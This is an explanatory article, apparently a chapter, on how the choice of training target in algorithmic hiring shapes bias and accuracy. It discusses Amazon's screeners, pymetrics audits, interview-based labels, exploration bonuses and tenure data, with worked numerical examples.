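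Deleting words did not change the label, whatever it was. If the labels favoured men, a model could still infer gender from other cues, as in the admissions experiment by Islev and colleagues. Suppose certain verbs are each twice as common on men's résumés as on women's, and appear independently of each other. Five of them on one résumé multiply the odds that a man wrote it by 2⁵, or 32. With 50,000 terms, nobody could find and delete every such combination. Amazon would have had to change the labels, change the people it was comparing, or check whom each model passed and reject the models that passed too few women.

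### A successor that looks for good performers

Amazon kept a much reduced version of the software for routine tasks such as removing duplicate profiles. One of Dastin's sources said a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

In 2022 Recode reported on a newer Amazon system, Automated Applicant Evaluation. According to ERE's summary of that reporting, the software compares applications with the résumés of current employees who perform well and selects those that are similar. It was meant to predict who would succeed in certain corporate and warehouse jobs and send them straight to an interview without a recruiter. An internal Amazon paper from 2021 claimed "precision comparable to that of the manual process" and no evidence of adverse impact.

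Precision is the share of the people a model selects who turn out to be correct choices. If it selects 100 people and 30 are correct, its precision is 0.30. The number means little without a definition of a correct choice. If a correct choice is someone who later passes the interview, software with the same precision as recruiters has matched them at finding people whom interviewers like. If a correct choice is someone who performs well a year later, the same precision supports a much stronger claim. Precision also doesn't count good applicants whom the model turned away.

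The newer system improved on the old one if the claim about adverse impact is right, but that claim comes from Amazon's own leaked paper, and ERE gives no selection rates to support it. Amazon can also find strong performers only among people it has hired, so a group it rarely hired will supply few examples, however good its members are.

### Fit with the people already there

Employers sometimes say they are looking for "fit", which can mean two things. One is how well a candidate suits a job. Goldman Sachs told Dastin about a résumé tool that tried to match candidates with the division where they would be the "best fit", and LinkedIn ranks candidates by their fit with a job posting. Amazon uses machine learning to suggest suitable roles to candidates, for example when the job they applied for has gone to someone else.

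The other target is fit with a culture, meaning the values and habits of the people who work somewhere. Fit is awkward to predict because personnel files have no obvious record of it. A builder can ask managers to rate it, but their ratings are partly opinions about who would be pleasant to work with. Or the builder can treat the current staff as the definition of the culture and measure how closely an applicant resembles them.

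When an employer defines fit as likeness to current staff, no later event could show that the model had made a mistake. If most people in a department went to the same few universities, someone from elsewhere is a poor fit by definition, even if she would have got on with everybody. An employer that wants something more specific, such as people who share credit or admit errors early, can try to record that behaviour and predict it.

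### How pymetrics turns employees into a target

Much more is public about pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games and that changed owners in 2022. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe how it builds a model:

1. The client chooses at least 50 employees who currently do the job. This choice is the main way in which the client influences the model.
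2. These incumbents play games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. The way they play supplies the features.
3. The vendor takes random profiles from its database of people who have played the same games.
4. A training procedure finds the combination of features that best separates the incumbents from the random profiles.
5. Each applicant plays the games and receives a score between 0 and 1. In the standard version, a score above 0.5 produces a recommendation.

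The models fail to recommend 41.8 per cent of applications on average. Bommasani and colleagues count these applications as rejected because the average position attracts 2,404 applications, too many for people to review. They did not observe employers' final decisions.

The label therefore records whether someone is one of the chosen employees or comes from the database. The negative examples are not people who did the job badly, so the model cannot learn how good and poor performers differ. A high score means an applicant plays like the chosen employees.

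Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the software in 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* describes the incumbents as high performers. They report that the client supplies performance data and a pymetrics analyst helps to choose suitable people. Bommasani and colleagues refer only to current employees. The accounts are compatible, and clients may vary in how strictly they choose. But even a strict client ends up comparing its best staff with the public, the third comparison in the call-centre example.

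There is a respectable argument for this design. By Bayes' rule:

P(good | play) = P(good) × (share of good workers who play this way ÷ share of all people who play this way)

P(good) is the proportion of good workers in the whole pool, so it is the same for every applicant. Ranking people by the ratio in brackets therefore ranks them by their chance of being good. A model can estimate that ratio by comparing good workers with random people, so it needs no examples of bad workers.

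The argument works only if the chosen employees are a fair sample of everyone who would do the job well. But they are people who applied to one firm, got through its earlier hiring process, accepted an offer and stayed. If the firm has always recruited from two universities, anything distinctive about how their graduates play will raise an applicant's score, whether or not it helps with the work.

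The model also learns from few examples. Wilson and colleagues report that the incumbent group typically contains 50 to 100 people, while the code they examined used 64 features. With so few people, some features will separate the groups by luck. The technique is a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between two groups of points. Wilson and colleagues consider it a reasonable choice for small datasets, and the vendor also checks its models on data held back from training.

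### Testing a model before anyone uses it

The vendor defends its models largely on grounds of fairness. pymetrics (2023) argues that software, unlike biased people, can at least be corrected, and says that it "proactively" debiases each of its algorithms. The debiasing happens before a client uses the model. According to Wilson and colleagues, the vendor assembles a separate set of players, typically more than 10,000, who have stated their race and gender, with equal proportions from each group. A data scientist runs models with different combinations of features on these players and compares the groups' pass rates.

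The vendor then deploys the best-predicting model among those that meet the four-fifths rule, the usual 0.8 threshold for the impact ratio. If no model both predicts well enough and meets the rule, the analyst may ask the client to reconsider which employees it chose. The vendor uses race and gender only for testing, not as features in the model.

This is a stronger safeguard than Amazon's edits because it checks who passes, regardless of which features the model uses. It can expose a combination of features that nobody would have thought to delete. But the labels stay the same unless the client picks different employees.

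Wilson and colleagues tested whether the code does what the vendor claims. They examined a blank template and seven completed projects, and tried to make the software release a biased model by giving it manipulated data about incumbents. It never did. It either found no model that passed or built one that did. Nothing in the code prevented a data scientist from uploading an untested model, but the vendor requires a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

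The vendor paid for this audit through a grant to Northeastern University, and four of the published paper's eight authors were vendor employees. The auditors received the money before they delivered their findings, kept the right to publish unfavourable results and did not reveal their tests in advance. In the academics' own report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues state that the vendor passed, subject to several limits on what they had examined.

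The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups. They did not investigate whether the games measure human abilities, whether those abilities matter for the job, or whether models still met the rule after clients began using them. With enough applicants, random selection would also satisfy the four-fifths rule. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

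### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues could see what happened after launch because the vendor gave them records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. The agreement allowed the vendor to ask them to remove confidential information, but not to veto the research.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The vendor's researchers had earlier pooled their data in the same way and also found no difference large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. But pooling can hide differences that run in opposite directions. For example, suppose two jobs each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants. If one model recommends 40 Black and 60 white applicants, and the other recommends 60 Black and 40 white applicants,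 together they recommend 100 people from each group, a ratio of 1. Yet within each job, the lower recommendation rate is only 0.67 times the higher one.

When Bommasani and colleagues took positions one at a time, as US guidelines do, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62 per cent of them, or 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. In each of the 82, the difference was also statistically significant, even after a correction for testing many positions at once. Without that correction there would have been 136. The results by group were:

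| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.62% | 25.87% |
| Asian | 5.32% | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 0.80% | 1.56% |
| White | 0.46% | 0.82% |

If Black applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended. For Asian applicants, the number is 29,320. Differences between men and women were rare. All these results are based on the roughly 40 per cent of applicants who stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing answers to make the total an underestimate, partly because they had to leave out positions where too few people answered.

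The researchers also looked at people who applied more than once. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent, or about 21, were not recommended for any of the ten. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any. As a rough comparison, if every position rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants at random, only about 3 per cent would be rejected all four times. Using each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies.

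Part of the explanation is that forty-two of the models served positions at more than one company, so an applicant to two of those companies could receive the same score twice. The vendor also reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so even different models may score the same results. The target may contribute too. If many models compare employees of large companies with random players from one database, they may all partly learn what employees of large companies have in common. Bommasani and colleagues did not test this last possibility.

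Few applicants, if any, seem to have been unacceptable to every model. At the researchers' request, the vendor ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and each of the 939 people with usable results received at least 52 recommendations. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and in a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions connected to their own through shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

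### Did the target cause the disparities?

The choice of target is a plausible cause of the disparities. If a client's current employees are mostly white, features that distinguish them from the people in the database may also distinguish white applicants from Black ones. But Bommasani and colleagues do not show that this happened, and other explanations fit their results. The games may produce different results for different groups, whichever employees a client chooses. Or applicants for a particular job may differ from the players on whom the vendor tested the model. A model could have an impact ratio of 0.85 among 10,000 players from many countries and 0.75 among the applicants for one job in London. In that case, the auditors' findings and those of Bommasani and colleagues could both be correct, since they tested the models on different people.

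A researcher could test how much the target matters by training two models on the same games and the same strong employees, one comparing those employees with random players and the other with weaker colleagues. If only the model that used random players produced adverse impact among real applicants, the comparison group would be the likely cause.

Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance, so they cannot tell whether the people the models rejected would have done the work well. Their finding of adverse impact does not depend on knowing that. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

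Evidence on performance may exist, because the process that Wilson and colleagues describe includes a later stage in which the vendor studies how well its clients' hires are doing. Comparing those results with the original scores would directly test their validity, though mostly among people the models had already recommended.

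## Does passing the interview make a good target?

An employer with too few performance records to train a model usually has plenty of interview results. At the large US company in *Hiring as Exploration*, nearly 49,000 people applied for professional jobs in 2016 and 2017. The company interviewed 2,617 of them, and each interview led to a decision. The researchers had performance ratings for only 296.

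Interviews also take up the company's own staff time, and nine in ten did not lead to a hire. If an employer only wants to waste fewer interviews, passing the interview is the right target. It becomes a proxy once the employer treats a pass as a sign that someone will do the job well.

### What interviewers reward and what they miss

Candidates at this company first work through a practical problem, often a business case, and those who do well meet people they might work for. The hiring team then grades each candidate's technical skills, communication and cultural fit, and votes on whether to make an offer. A model trained on the results learns which CVs tend to win those votes, which may reflect the team's taste in people as well as the candidates' ability. *Hiring as Exploration* mentions an audit of one CV-screening model, which found that the two features the model favoured most were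 the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school.

Suppose interviewers at Maria's call centre pass 60 per cent of talkative applicants and 30 per cent of quiet ones, although talkative and quiet employees sell equally well. A model trained on interview results will score talkative applicants twice as high. If no interviewer tests for patience with angry callers, the model's scores won't reflect it.

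An employer can also train the algorithm on the recruiter's earlier choice of whom to interview, which is easier to predict. In the *Hiring as Exploration* data, a model of the recruiters' choices ranked an interviewed applicant above a rejected one 77 per cent of the time. A model of the final outcome ranked a hired interviewee above one who was not hired only 64 per cent of the time. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, which uses records from eight technology companies, reports the same pattern, with 83 per cent for screening decisions and 68 per cent for interview results.

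Yet at the first company, interviewees with the kind of CV recruiters preferred were no more likely to be hired than the others. A vendor that advertised the 77 per cent figure would be selling the model that is more accurate but predicts a worse target.

### How inconsistent recruiters can help a model

A model trained on biased decisions may still improve on them if the decisions were inconsistent enough. Cowgill (2020) explains this argument in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* using the example of a recruiter who repeatedly must choose one of two candidates to interview.

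Suppose one candidate always comes from a famous university and the other does not. Those from famous universities pass the interview 30 per cent of the time, and the others 60 per cent. The recruiter prefers famous universities, but now and then a good mood, a rushed afternoon or some other accident makes him pick the other candidate. The records count everyone without an offer as a failure, including people who had no interview. A model trained on these records then always picks the type with more offers per applicant:

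| How often the recruiter picks the other candidate | Offers per 100 applicants, famous universities | Offers per 100 applicants, others | Type the model picks | Interviews passed, recruiter's picks | Interviews passed, model's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 0 | Famous | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 24 | 12 | Famous | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 18 | 24 | Others | 42% | 60% |

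If the recruiter never varies, the model copies him. With a little variation, the model does worse than he did, because it removes the accidents that sometimes gave the better candidate a chance. With more variation, the records contain enough successful interviews for the model to prefer the better type. Writing *q* for the share of occasions on which the recruiter picks the better type, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ for the better and worse types' pass rates, the model gets the ranking right when:

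*q* × *p*₁ > (1 − *q*) × *p*₀

In the example, *q* has to exceed one third. If the pass rates were 90 and 10 per cent, it would only have to exceed one tenth, so less noise is enough for a model to correct a worse mistake. Even a model that corrects the mistake will usually understate the difference between the types. In the last row of the table, the better type appears to be 1.33 times as good as the other, when it is really twice as good.

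Experts tend to be consistent, and Cowgill (2019) warns in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* that their labels may be a poor choice of training data if they contain too little noise. A model fits past decisions best when they were perfectly consistent, but that is also when it has the least chance of improving on them.

Cowgill assumes that the random part of a recruiter's decisions is unrelated to how good the candidate is, and that the recruiter knows nothing useful beyond what is in the records. Rambachan and Roth instead assume that the manager's private impressions are informative. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the job and on how much the recruiter sees.

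Choosing interviewees more randomly also cannot correct for prejudice in the interview. Suppose interviewers are so hard on candidates from lesser-known universities that only 20 per cent pass, although 60 per cent deserve to. Even if the recruiter decided whom to interview by tossing a coin, the records would contain 10 offers per 100 of these applicants against 15 for the famous universities, and the model trained on them would wrongly favour applicants from the famous universities. Cowgill finds the same in an extension of his model, where no amount of noise in selection helps once interviewers discount one group's success heavily enough.

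### An experiment with software engineers

Cowgill tested the idea at a large multinational that was hiring software engineers in one location. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications, each labelled by whether the applicant received an offer. Rambachan and Roth associate this labelling with bias inheritance, so the model could well have been biased.

The model scored about 40,000 new applications and flagged around 800 people whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10 per cent. A random half of them got an interview automatically. The rest went to the human screeners as usual. The screeners did not know what the model had recommended, and the interviewers did not know how each candidate had been selected.

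When the screeners decided, they interviewed about half of the flagged applicants. Automatic interviews raised this to about 80 per cent, and most of the rest had withdrawn. Cowgill estimated the pass rate of the extra interviewees by dividing the extra offers by the extra interviews. If each group had 400 people, the company would have interviewed about 320 in the group with automatic interviews and 200 in the other. The estimated pass rate for the 120 extra interviewees was 37 per cent, or about 44 offers. The screeners would have rejected these people, most often for a lack of qualifications.

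According to Cowgill, candidates whom only the model chose were 14 per cent more likely to pass than those whom both the model and the screeners chose, and about 87 per cent of them accepted their offers. They were more likely to be women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, or people without a referral or previous experience. Interviewers rated them no higher for general aptitude but higher for leadership and cultural fit. That may mean the model found social skills the screeners had missed, or that it had learned what this company's interviewers like.

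A model that gives inexperience a negative weight can still help inexperienced applicants if the screeners penalise inexperience more. Someone who inspected only the model's weights would misjudge whom it helped.

The 2020 paper is an unfinished draft with blanks where several comparison figures should be, and Cowgill lists it among his working papers. In the experiment, the model could not reject anyone, because applicants with low scores still went to the screeners. The experiment is therefore evidence for using a model to add people to the interview list. If the model had replaced the screeners, nobody would have reviewed the good applicants it underrated.

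### A bonus for unfamiliar applicants

A company that replaces inconsistent recruiters with a consistent model loses the accidental experiments that made the model useful, but it can run deliberate ones instead. Li, Raymond and Bergman test this in *Hiring as Exploration*, drawing on what computer scientists call bandit problems, named after the slot machine. A gambler with several machines has to decide when to play the one that has paid best so far (exploitation) and when to try another to find out what it pays (exploration).

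An ordinary hiring model only exploits. It ranks applicants by their predicted chance of success, even if it has seen hardly anyone like them. The alternative that the three economists built adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants whose features are unusual in the training data. With a single feature, the formula is:

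bonus = |applicant's value − average value| / √(sum of squared differences from the average in the training data)

Suppose that 100 of 2,500 past interviewees had a theatre degree. The average value of "has a theatre degree" is then 0.04, and the sum of squared differences from that average is 96. A theatre graduate's bonus is 0.96/√96, or 0.098, which adds 0.19 to her score. Everyone else gains less than 0.01. If the model gives the theatre graduate an 8 per cent chance of being hired and a business graduate a 20 per cent chance, their scores are 0.27 and 0.21, so the theatre graduate gets the interview.

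After the company has interviewed another 400 theatre graduates, the bonus shrinks to 0.08. If they did badly and the prediction is still 8 per cent, a theatre graduate now scores 0.16 and ranks below the business graduate, who scores 0.22. If they did well and the prediction has risen to 20 per cent, she scores 0.28 and stays ahead. The real model calculates the bonus from all of its features together, including race, gender, education and work history.

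The researchers trained their models on people whom the company had interviewed, with a yes for those who received an offer and accepted it. They then simulated choosing among nearly 40,000 applicants from January 2018 to April 2019, updating the models after every 100:

| | Recruiters | Model without bonus | Model with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
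| Women's share of interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |

About 13 per cent of applicants were Black or Hispanic. Compared with the recruiters' choices, exploiting past data cut these applicants' share of interviews by more than half, while the bonus more than doubled it, with a fairly small loss in hiring yield. Their share under the bonus showed no clear decline over the 16 months. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the features, that share fell from 24 to 14 per cent, which was still above the recruiters' figure.

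The hiring yields for the two models are estimates, because the company did not run the models on live applicants. The researchers knew what happened only to applicants whom recruiters had approved for an interview, so they used them to stand in for similar applicants who were not interviewed. If recruiters approved one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each of those interviewees counted as ten. This works if the recruiters could not see useful information missing from the data, which is plausible because they never met the applicants. The researchers also checked this by comparing recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. Recruiters who approved few people did not find better candidates than those who approved many, although they should have if they had been spotting talent that the data missed.

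The models still optimise for the company's own approval. Exploration can reveal that interviewers like a kind of applicant whom recruiters used to screen out, but if interviewers dislike a kind of applicant who would do excellent work, each of those applicants is labelled "no" and the model can't learn that they would do well. The researchers acknowledge that their labels depend on managers' discretion, and present the results as a test of whether a model can improve decisions by the firm's own standards. A "hired" label also depends on whether the applicant accepts the offer, so a model might learn to favour people who have few other offers.

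### Why a screen should disagree with the manager

The advice in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* to choose the less manager-like of two equally accurate algorithms relies on a general fact about combining opinions. Suppose a screening score and a manager's score each correlate 0.5 with how good a hire someone would be. If the employer averages the two scores, the average correlates with quality at:

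0.5 × √(2 / (1 + agreement))

Here agreement means the correlation between the two scores. If it is 0, the average of the scores correlates 0.71 with quality. If it is 0.43, roughly the level the researchers estimated for real screeners and managers, the average correlates 0.59 with quality. If the two scores agree completely, the average correlates 0.50, no better than one score alone. A real employer screens first and interviews afterwards instead of averaging, but the same logic applies.

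Disagreement is valuable only if the screen is also accurate. Random numbers would disagree with every manager and tell the employer nothing. The paper therefore compares four ways to train a screen:

| Training target | Effect |
|---|---|
| Past screeners' decisions | Plenty of data, but little control over either accuracy or agreement |
| Managers' scores | The highest possible agreement with the manager |
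| Job performance | The best accuracy, with agreement left to chance |
| Job performance and managers' scores together | Accurate predictions that add to the manager's opinion |

The last method trains a model to predict performance while discouraging it from reproducing the manager's scores. Firms without performance data cannot use this method and usually train on past screening decisions instead. For example, LinkedIn's recruiting tool learns from recruiters' choices because LinkedIn cannot see how people perform once hired.

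Employers can also raise agreement between screeners and the model by accident. In Cowgill's experiment, when screeners judged flagged applicants without knowing the model's choice, they agreed with it about 60 per cent of the time, excluding applicants who had withdrawn. When the company told them the model's choice, they agreed 85 per cent of the time.

Agreement between the screening and the manager also affects who gets hired. Some firms put equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. If more men than women apply, the women on the list will have lower screening scores on average. A manager who judges by the same criteria as the screening will then reject more of the women and undo much of the policy's effect, even without prejudice. A manager who uses different criteria has no such reason to prefer the men.

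*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* estimates the size of this effect from nearly 800,000 applications for about 3,600 jobs. In jobs where women were a minority of applicants, their share went from 31 per cent of applicants to 50 per cent of the shortlist, which was split equally between men and women, and then to 41 per cent of those left after the first interview. In engineering and technical jobs, where screeners and managers agreed more than average, the figures were 23, 50 and 36 per cent.

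The researchers propose shortlisting equal numbers of men and women whose predicted manager scores are also similar. This uses the model of the manager's approval to balance the shortlist rather than as the target. In simulations, this method produced more female hires than any of the six other methods they tried, with little loss of quality. But their data contained no measure of job performance, so they generated quality scores from assumed correlations, and the finding about quality depends on those assumptions.

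### Interview success as proof of quality

Companies often cite interview pass rates as evidence that their software works. The more closely a screen copies the interviewers, the higher the pass rate will be. A perfect copy would have a pass rate of 100 per cent even if the interviewers were bad at choosing staff.

Amazon says that, among candidates who reach the interview stage, those evaluated with its job-matching technology are 24 per cent more likely to receive a positive outcome after the first set of interviews than those evaluated without it. An increase of that size would raise a rate of 25 in 100, for example, to 31 in 100. Amazon calls these results early and does not state the actual rates, how it chose the comparison group, or whether interviewers knew about the match. In an earlier account of software that moves some applicants forward without a recruiter's review, Amazon judged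 success similarly, by how many people reached the next interview step and ultimately joined.

A higher pass rate could also come from interviewing fewer people. Suppose a company interviews 100 people and passes 30. It then installs software, interviews only the 50 with the highest scores, and passes 20. The pass rate rises from 30 to 40 per cent, but the company loses ten people it would have approved.

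A randomised trial with blinded interviewers deals with some of these problems. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job to one of two processes. In the conventional process, software scored résumés and recruiters used the scores to choose whom to interview. In the other, applicants were invited to an interview with an AI system that graded their skills, and recruiters used its reports. People from both processes then had the same final interview with human interviewers, who did not know which process each person had been through.

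In the AI group, 54 per cent passed the final interview, compared with 34 per cent in the other group. Only 35 people from each group reached that interview, so these rates represent about 19 passes and 12 passes. The standard error is 12 percentage points, which puts the plausible range for the difference at roughly −4 to 44 points. The trial is encouraging, but its main result is compatible with no effect. Two of the researchers worked for micro1, the company that makes the system.

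Even if the difference is real, the AI interview had an advantage in predicting the final interview results because it asked applicants about the skills the job required, much as a human interviewer would. Someone who explains code well in one conversation will probably do so in the next, whether or not she writes good code. Nobody trained this system on the final interview results, but the trial used them as its criterion, so the same doubt applies to them.

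### Evidence from outside the interview room

To show that passing an interview is informative, researchers need an outcome that the interviewers did not decide. Aka and colleagues checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles five months later for new jobs elsewhere. Of the people who passed the AI interview, 23 per cent had found one, compared with 18 per cent of those with top résumé scores. Other employers made these hiring decisions, so the result doesn't depend on one company's preferences, but they probably relied on interviews too. The people who passed the AI interview may also have been looking harder for work, since it took up to 45 minutes and only about a quarter of those invited completed it.

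*A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on recorded interviews, similarly reports that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in finding jobs substantially better than human recruiters. However, finding a job is different from performing well in it.

Cowgill measured the work more directly, by counting the lines of code that new engineers added and deleted each day. By this measure, the extra people the model had brought in were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive than those the screeners had picked. If output follows a bell curve, the average extra recruit was ahead of about 58 to 66 per cent of the comparison group. The company did not reward staff for these counts, so they had little reason to inflate them, and colleagues reviewed every contribution. Still, a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines. The sample was also small, with about 38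 extra hires based on the round numbers used earlier.

The evidence on performance in *Hiring as Exploration* is weaker. The researchers had mid-year ratings for 180 employees and promotion records for 233. People with higher scores from the bonus model were more likely to be promoted, but not clearly more likely to get a top rating. The pattern was the reverse for a version of the model trained on offers instead of hires. People with the kind of application that recruiters preferred were less likely to get top ratings. That could happen even with sensible recruiters, because someone with an unpromising application usually gets hired only after an unusually good interview. Ratings and promotions are also managers' opinions, though managers form them after months of seeing someone work.

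The largest experiment tracked people after they were hired. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. The AI changed the information recruiters had but did not score applicants.

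Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to be at work after 30 days. The increase in offers could mean only that recruiters liked the AI's transcripts. But starting the job also depends on the applicant, and staying for a month depends on both the employee and the employer, so these two results reflect more than the recruiters' opinion.

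These figures do not show whether each recruit was a better match. If 18 per cent more people started and 17 per cent more were still there a month later, the share of starters who stayed should be almost the same in both groups (1.17/1.18 is about 0.99). On those figures, the company had more people at work after a month mainly because more had started. Chicago Booth also reports that, among people who started, those the AI had interviewed were 6 per cent more likely to last 30 days. This does not fit the other two figures. It may come from a different sample or calculation, but the summary does not explain the difference.

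## Does predicting who will stay find good employees?

Length of employment, or tenure, is a convenient target because an employer can calculate it from the start and leaving dates in its payroll records, which cover everyone it has hired. Managers don't have to fill in rating forms. Maria's call centre uses tenure when it predicts whether a new hire will stay twelve months.

### From two dates to a label

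Employees who haven't left yet have a start date but no leaving date. Suppose 400 of the call centre's 600 records are for people hired more than a year ago, and the other 200 are for people hired exactly six months ago. Of the 400, 300 reached six months and 240 reached twelve, so 60 per cent get a yes for lasting a year. Of the 200, 50 have already left and get a no. The other 150 are still at work, and nobody knows whether they will last the year. Statisticians call such records censored, because they show only the minimum length of a stay.

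Deleting only the 150 recent hires who are still employed leaves 240 yes labels among 450 people, or 53 per cent, which is too low. Every recent hire still in the data then has a no. If the company began recruiting at a local college six months ago, the model will learn that people from that college always leave. To avoid this, the builder has to exclude all 200 recent hires, including the 50 who have gone. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) measured whether people stayed three, six or twelve months, and for each milestone they used only people who had started at least that long before their data ended.

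The drawback is that a twelve-month label can only use people who joined at least a year ago, when pay and the local job market may have been different. A survival model can use recent hires too. For each period, it estimates the chance that someone employed at the start will still be there at the end. At the call centre, 450 of all 600 people reached six months (75 per cent), and of the 300 of them whom the company could follow further, 240 reached twelve (80 per cent). Multiplying the two gives 60 per cent again, but the estimate for the first six months now includes the recent hires. In practice, survival models use much shorter periods and let each feature raise or lower the risk of leaving. They still assume that recent hires will behave like earlier ones, which may be wrong if the company has just cut pay.

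Censoring can mislead people who look only at averages. In the data Hoffman and colleagues used, 21 per cent of the people hired were still employed, and average stays were shorter after employers introduced a hiring test than before. But the people hired before the test had started about 16 months earlier on average, so they had had more time to build up tenure. When the researchers compared people who started at the same time, they found that the test lengthened stays.

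Start and end dates don't show why someone left. If the label records only whether an employee stayed twelve months, someone fired for theft in month five counts the same as someone who left that month to go back to university. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a retail chain whose records distinguished such exits. Theft, insubordination and abandoning the job counted as dismissal for cause, while returning to school, moving away and finding another job counted as neutral or positive exits.

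If records show why each employee left, a builder can train one model to predict dismissal and another to predict resignation. In the dismissal model, someone who resigns in month five is censored at that point, meaning the model treats whether they would have been dismissed later as unknown. This works less well if people resign because they expect to be dismissed. The builder also needs a rule for promotions, since an employee promoted to another department has left the job without failing at it.

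### A personality test in 1,363 shops

The chain that Autor and Scarborough studied had 1,363 shops in 47 US states, each with about 10 to 20 staff who ran the tills, stocked shelves and helped customers. Most were between 18 and 30 and, as far as the researchers could tell, earned the minimum wage. Among workers who had left, half had stayed 99 days or less. The company tried testing job applicants because managers thought turnover was too high.

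Before June 1999, applicants filled in a paper form and the shop's manager interviewed those who looked promising. Over the next year, the company installed computer kiosks from Unicru, where applicants answered 100 personality questions in about 20 minutes. The manager then received a colour rating for each applicant: red for the lowest quarter of scores, yellow for the next quarter and green for the top half. The company strongly discouraged managers from hiring red applicants, who made up fewer than 1 per cent of hires. Managers still interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire.

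Shops received their kiosks at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in shops that had started testing with the change over the same months in shops that had not. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2004), the working paper behind the article, analyses 33,924 hires, 8,363 of whom had taken the test. Testing raised the average stay by about 22 days, or 12 per cent, and the median by 8 or 9 days. Resignations fell clearly and dismissals for cause fell modestly, so the longer stays did not come from the company keeping people it should have sacked.

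The researchers worried that judging workers by tenure would undervalue good temporary ones, such as capable students who take a summer job. They repeated the analysis without anyone hired in May, June, November or December and got similar results.

Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on the test, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below. Although managers avoided low scorers, the estimated change in each group's share of hires was less than half a percentage point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Average stays lengthened by 23 days for both Black and white employees. The estimate for Hispanic employees was 13 days, but it was too imprecise to show a real difference from the other groups.

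Autor and Scarborough explain this by comparing the test with the interviews managers already used. A manager's new opinion is roughly a weighted average of the old opinion and the test score. Suppose managers already judged Black applicants to be 0.19 lower on average, and test scores have the same gap. The gap in the combined judgement is then still 0.19, whatever weight the test gets. The test helps managers choose better within each group, but it doesn't move jobs from one group to the other. If managers had previously seen no gap and gave the test a weight of 0.4, a gap of about 0.08 would appear and they would hire fewer Black applicants. A test with a score gap can therefore leave minority hiring unchanged, provided that managers' existing judgements have the same gap.

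The researchers had no record of who applied before the kiosks arrived, so they had to assume that the mix of applicants at each shop stayed roughly the same. Scarborough, one of the two researchers, worked for the company that owned the test. Autor obtained the data under an agreement that required only that the findings be factually accurate.

They go further and conclude, from simulations of six possible combinations of bias, that both the interviews and the test were probably unbiased. But the simulations measure productivity by tenure, so they can show that the test did not underestimate how long Black applicants would stay, but not whether short stays meant poor work.

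Some of the short stays had more to do with the shop than with the employee. Black and Hispanic employees left sooner than white employees on average, but about 40 per cent of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared people at the same shop. Minority employees were more likely to work in shops that everyone left quickly. Suppose 70 per cent of staff last a year at a pleasant shop and 40 per cent at an unpleasant one, regardless of race. If 80 per cent of white staff work at the pleasant shop and 80 per cent of Black staff at the unpleasant one, then 64 per cent of white staff and 46 per cent of Black staff last the year. A model trained without data on the shop could treat that 18-point gap as a difference between the employees themselves.

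### When managers overruled the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied a similar test at 15 companies. The job, which their data provider did not let them name, was low-skilled, mostly solitary service work, comparable to data entry, marking standardised tests or answering calls. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires, a third of them made after testing began. The vendor built its questionnaire by finding the answers that best predicted success at work, and advertised the test as a way to reduce turnover.

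Here too, the companies introduced the test at different times in different places. The test lengthened stays by just over 25 per cent. It raised the chance of lasting six months by 6 percentage points and the chance of lasting a year by 7.5. The median completed stay was 99 days, the same as in the shops, and one in six workers left after only a month. A 30-day label, like the one in Jabarian and Henkel's interview experiment, would therefore miss most of the turnover in jobs like these.

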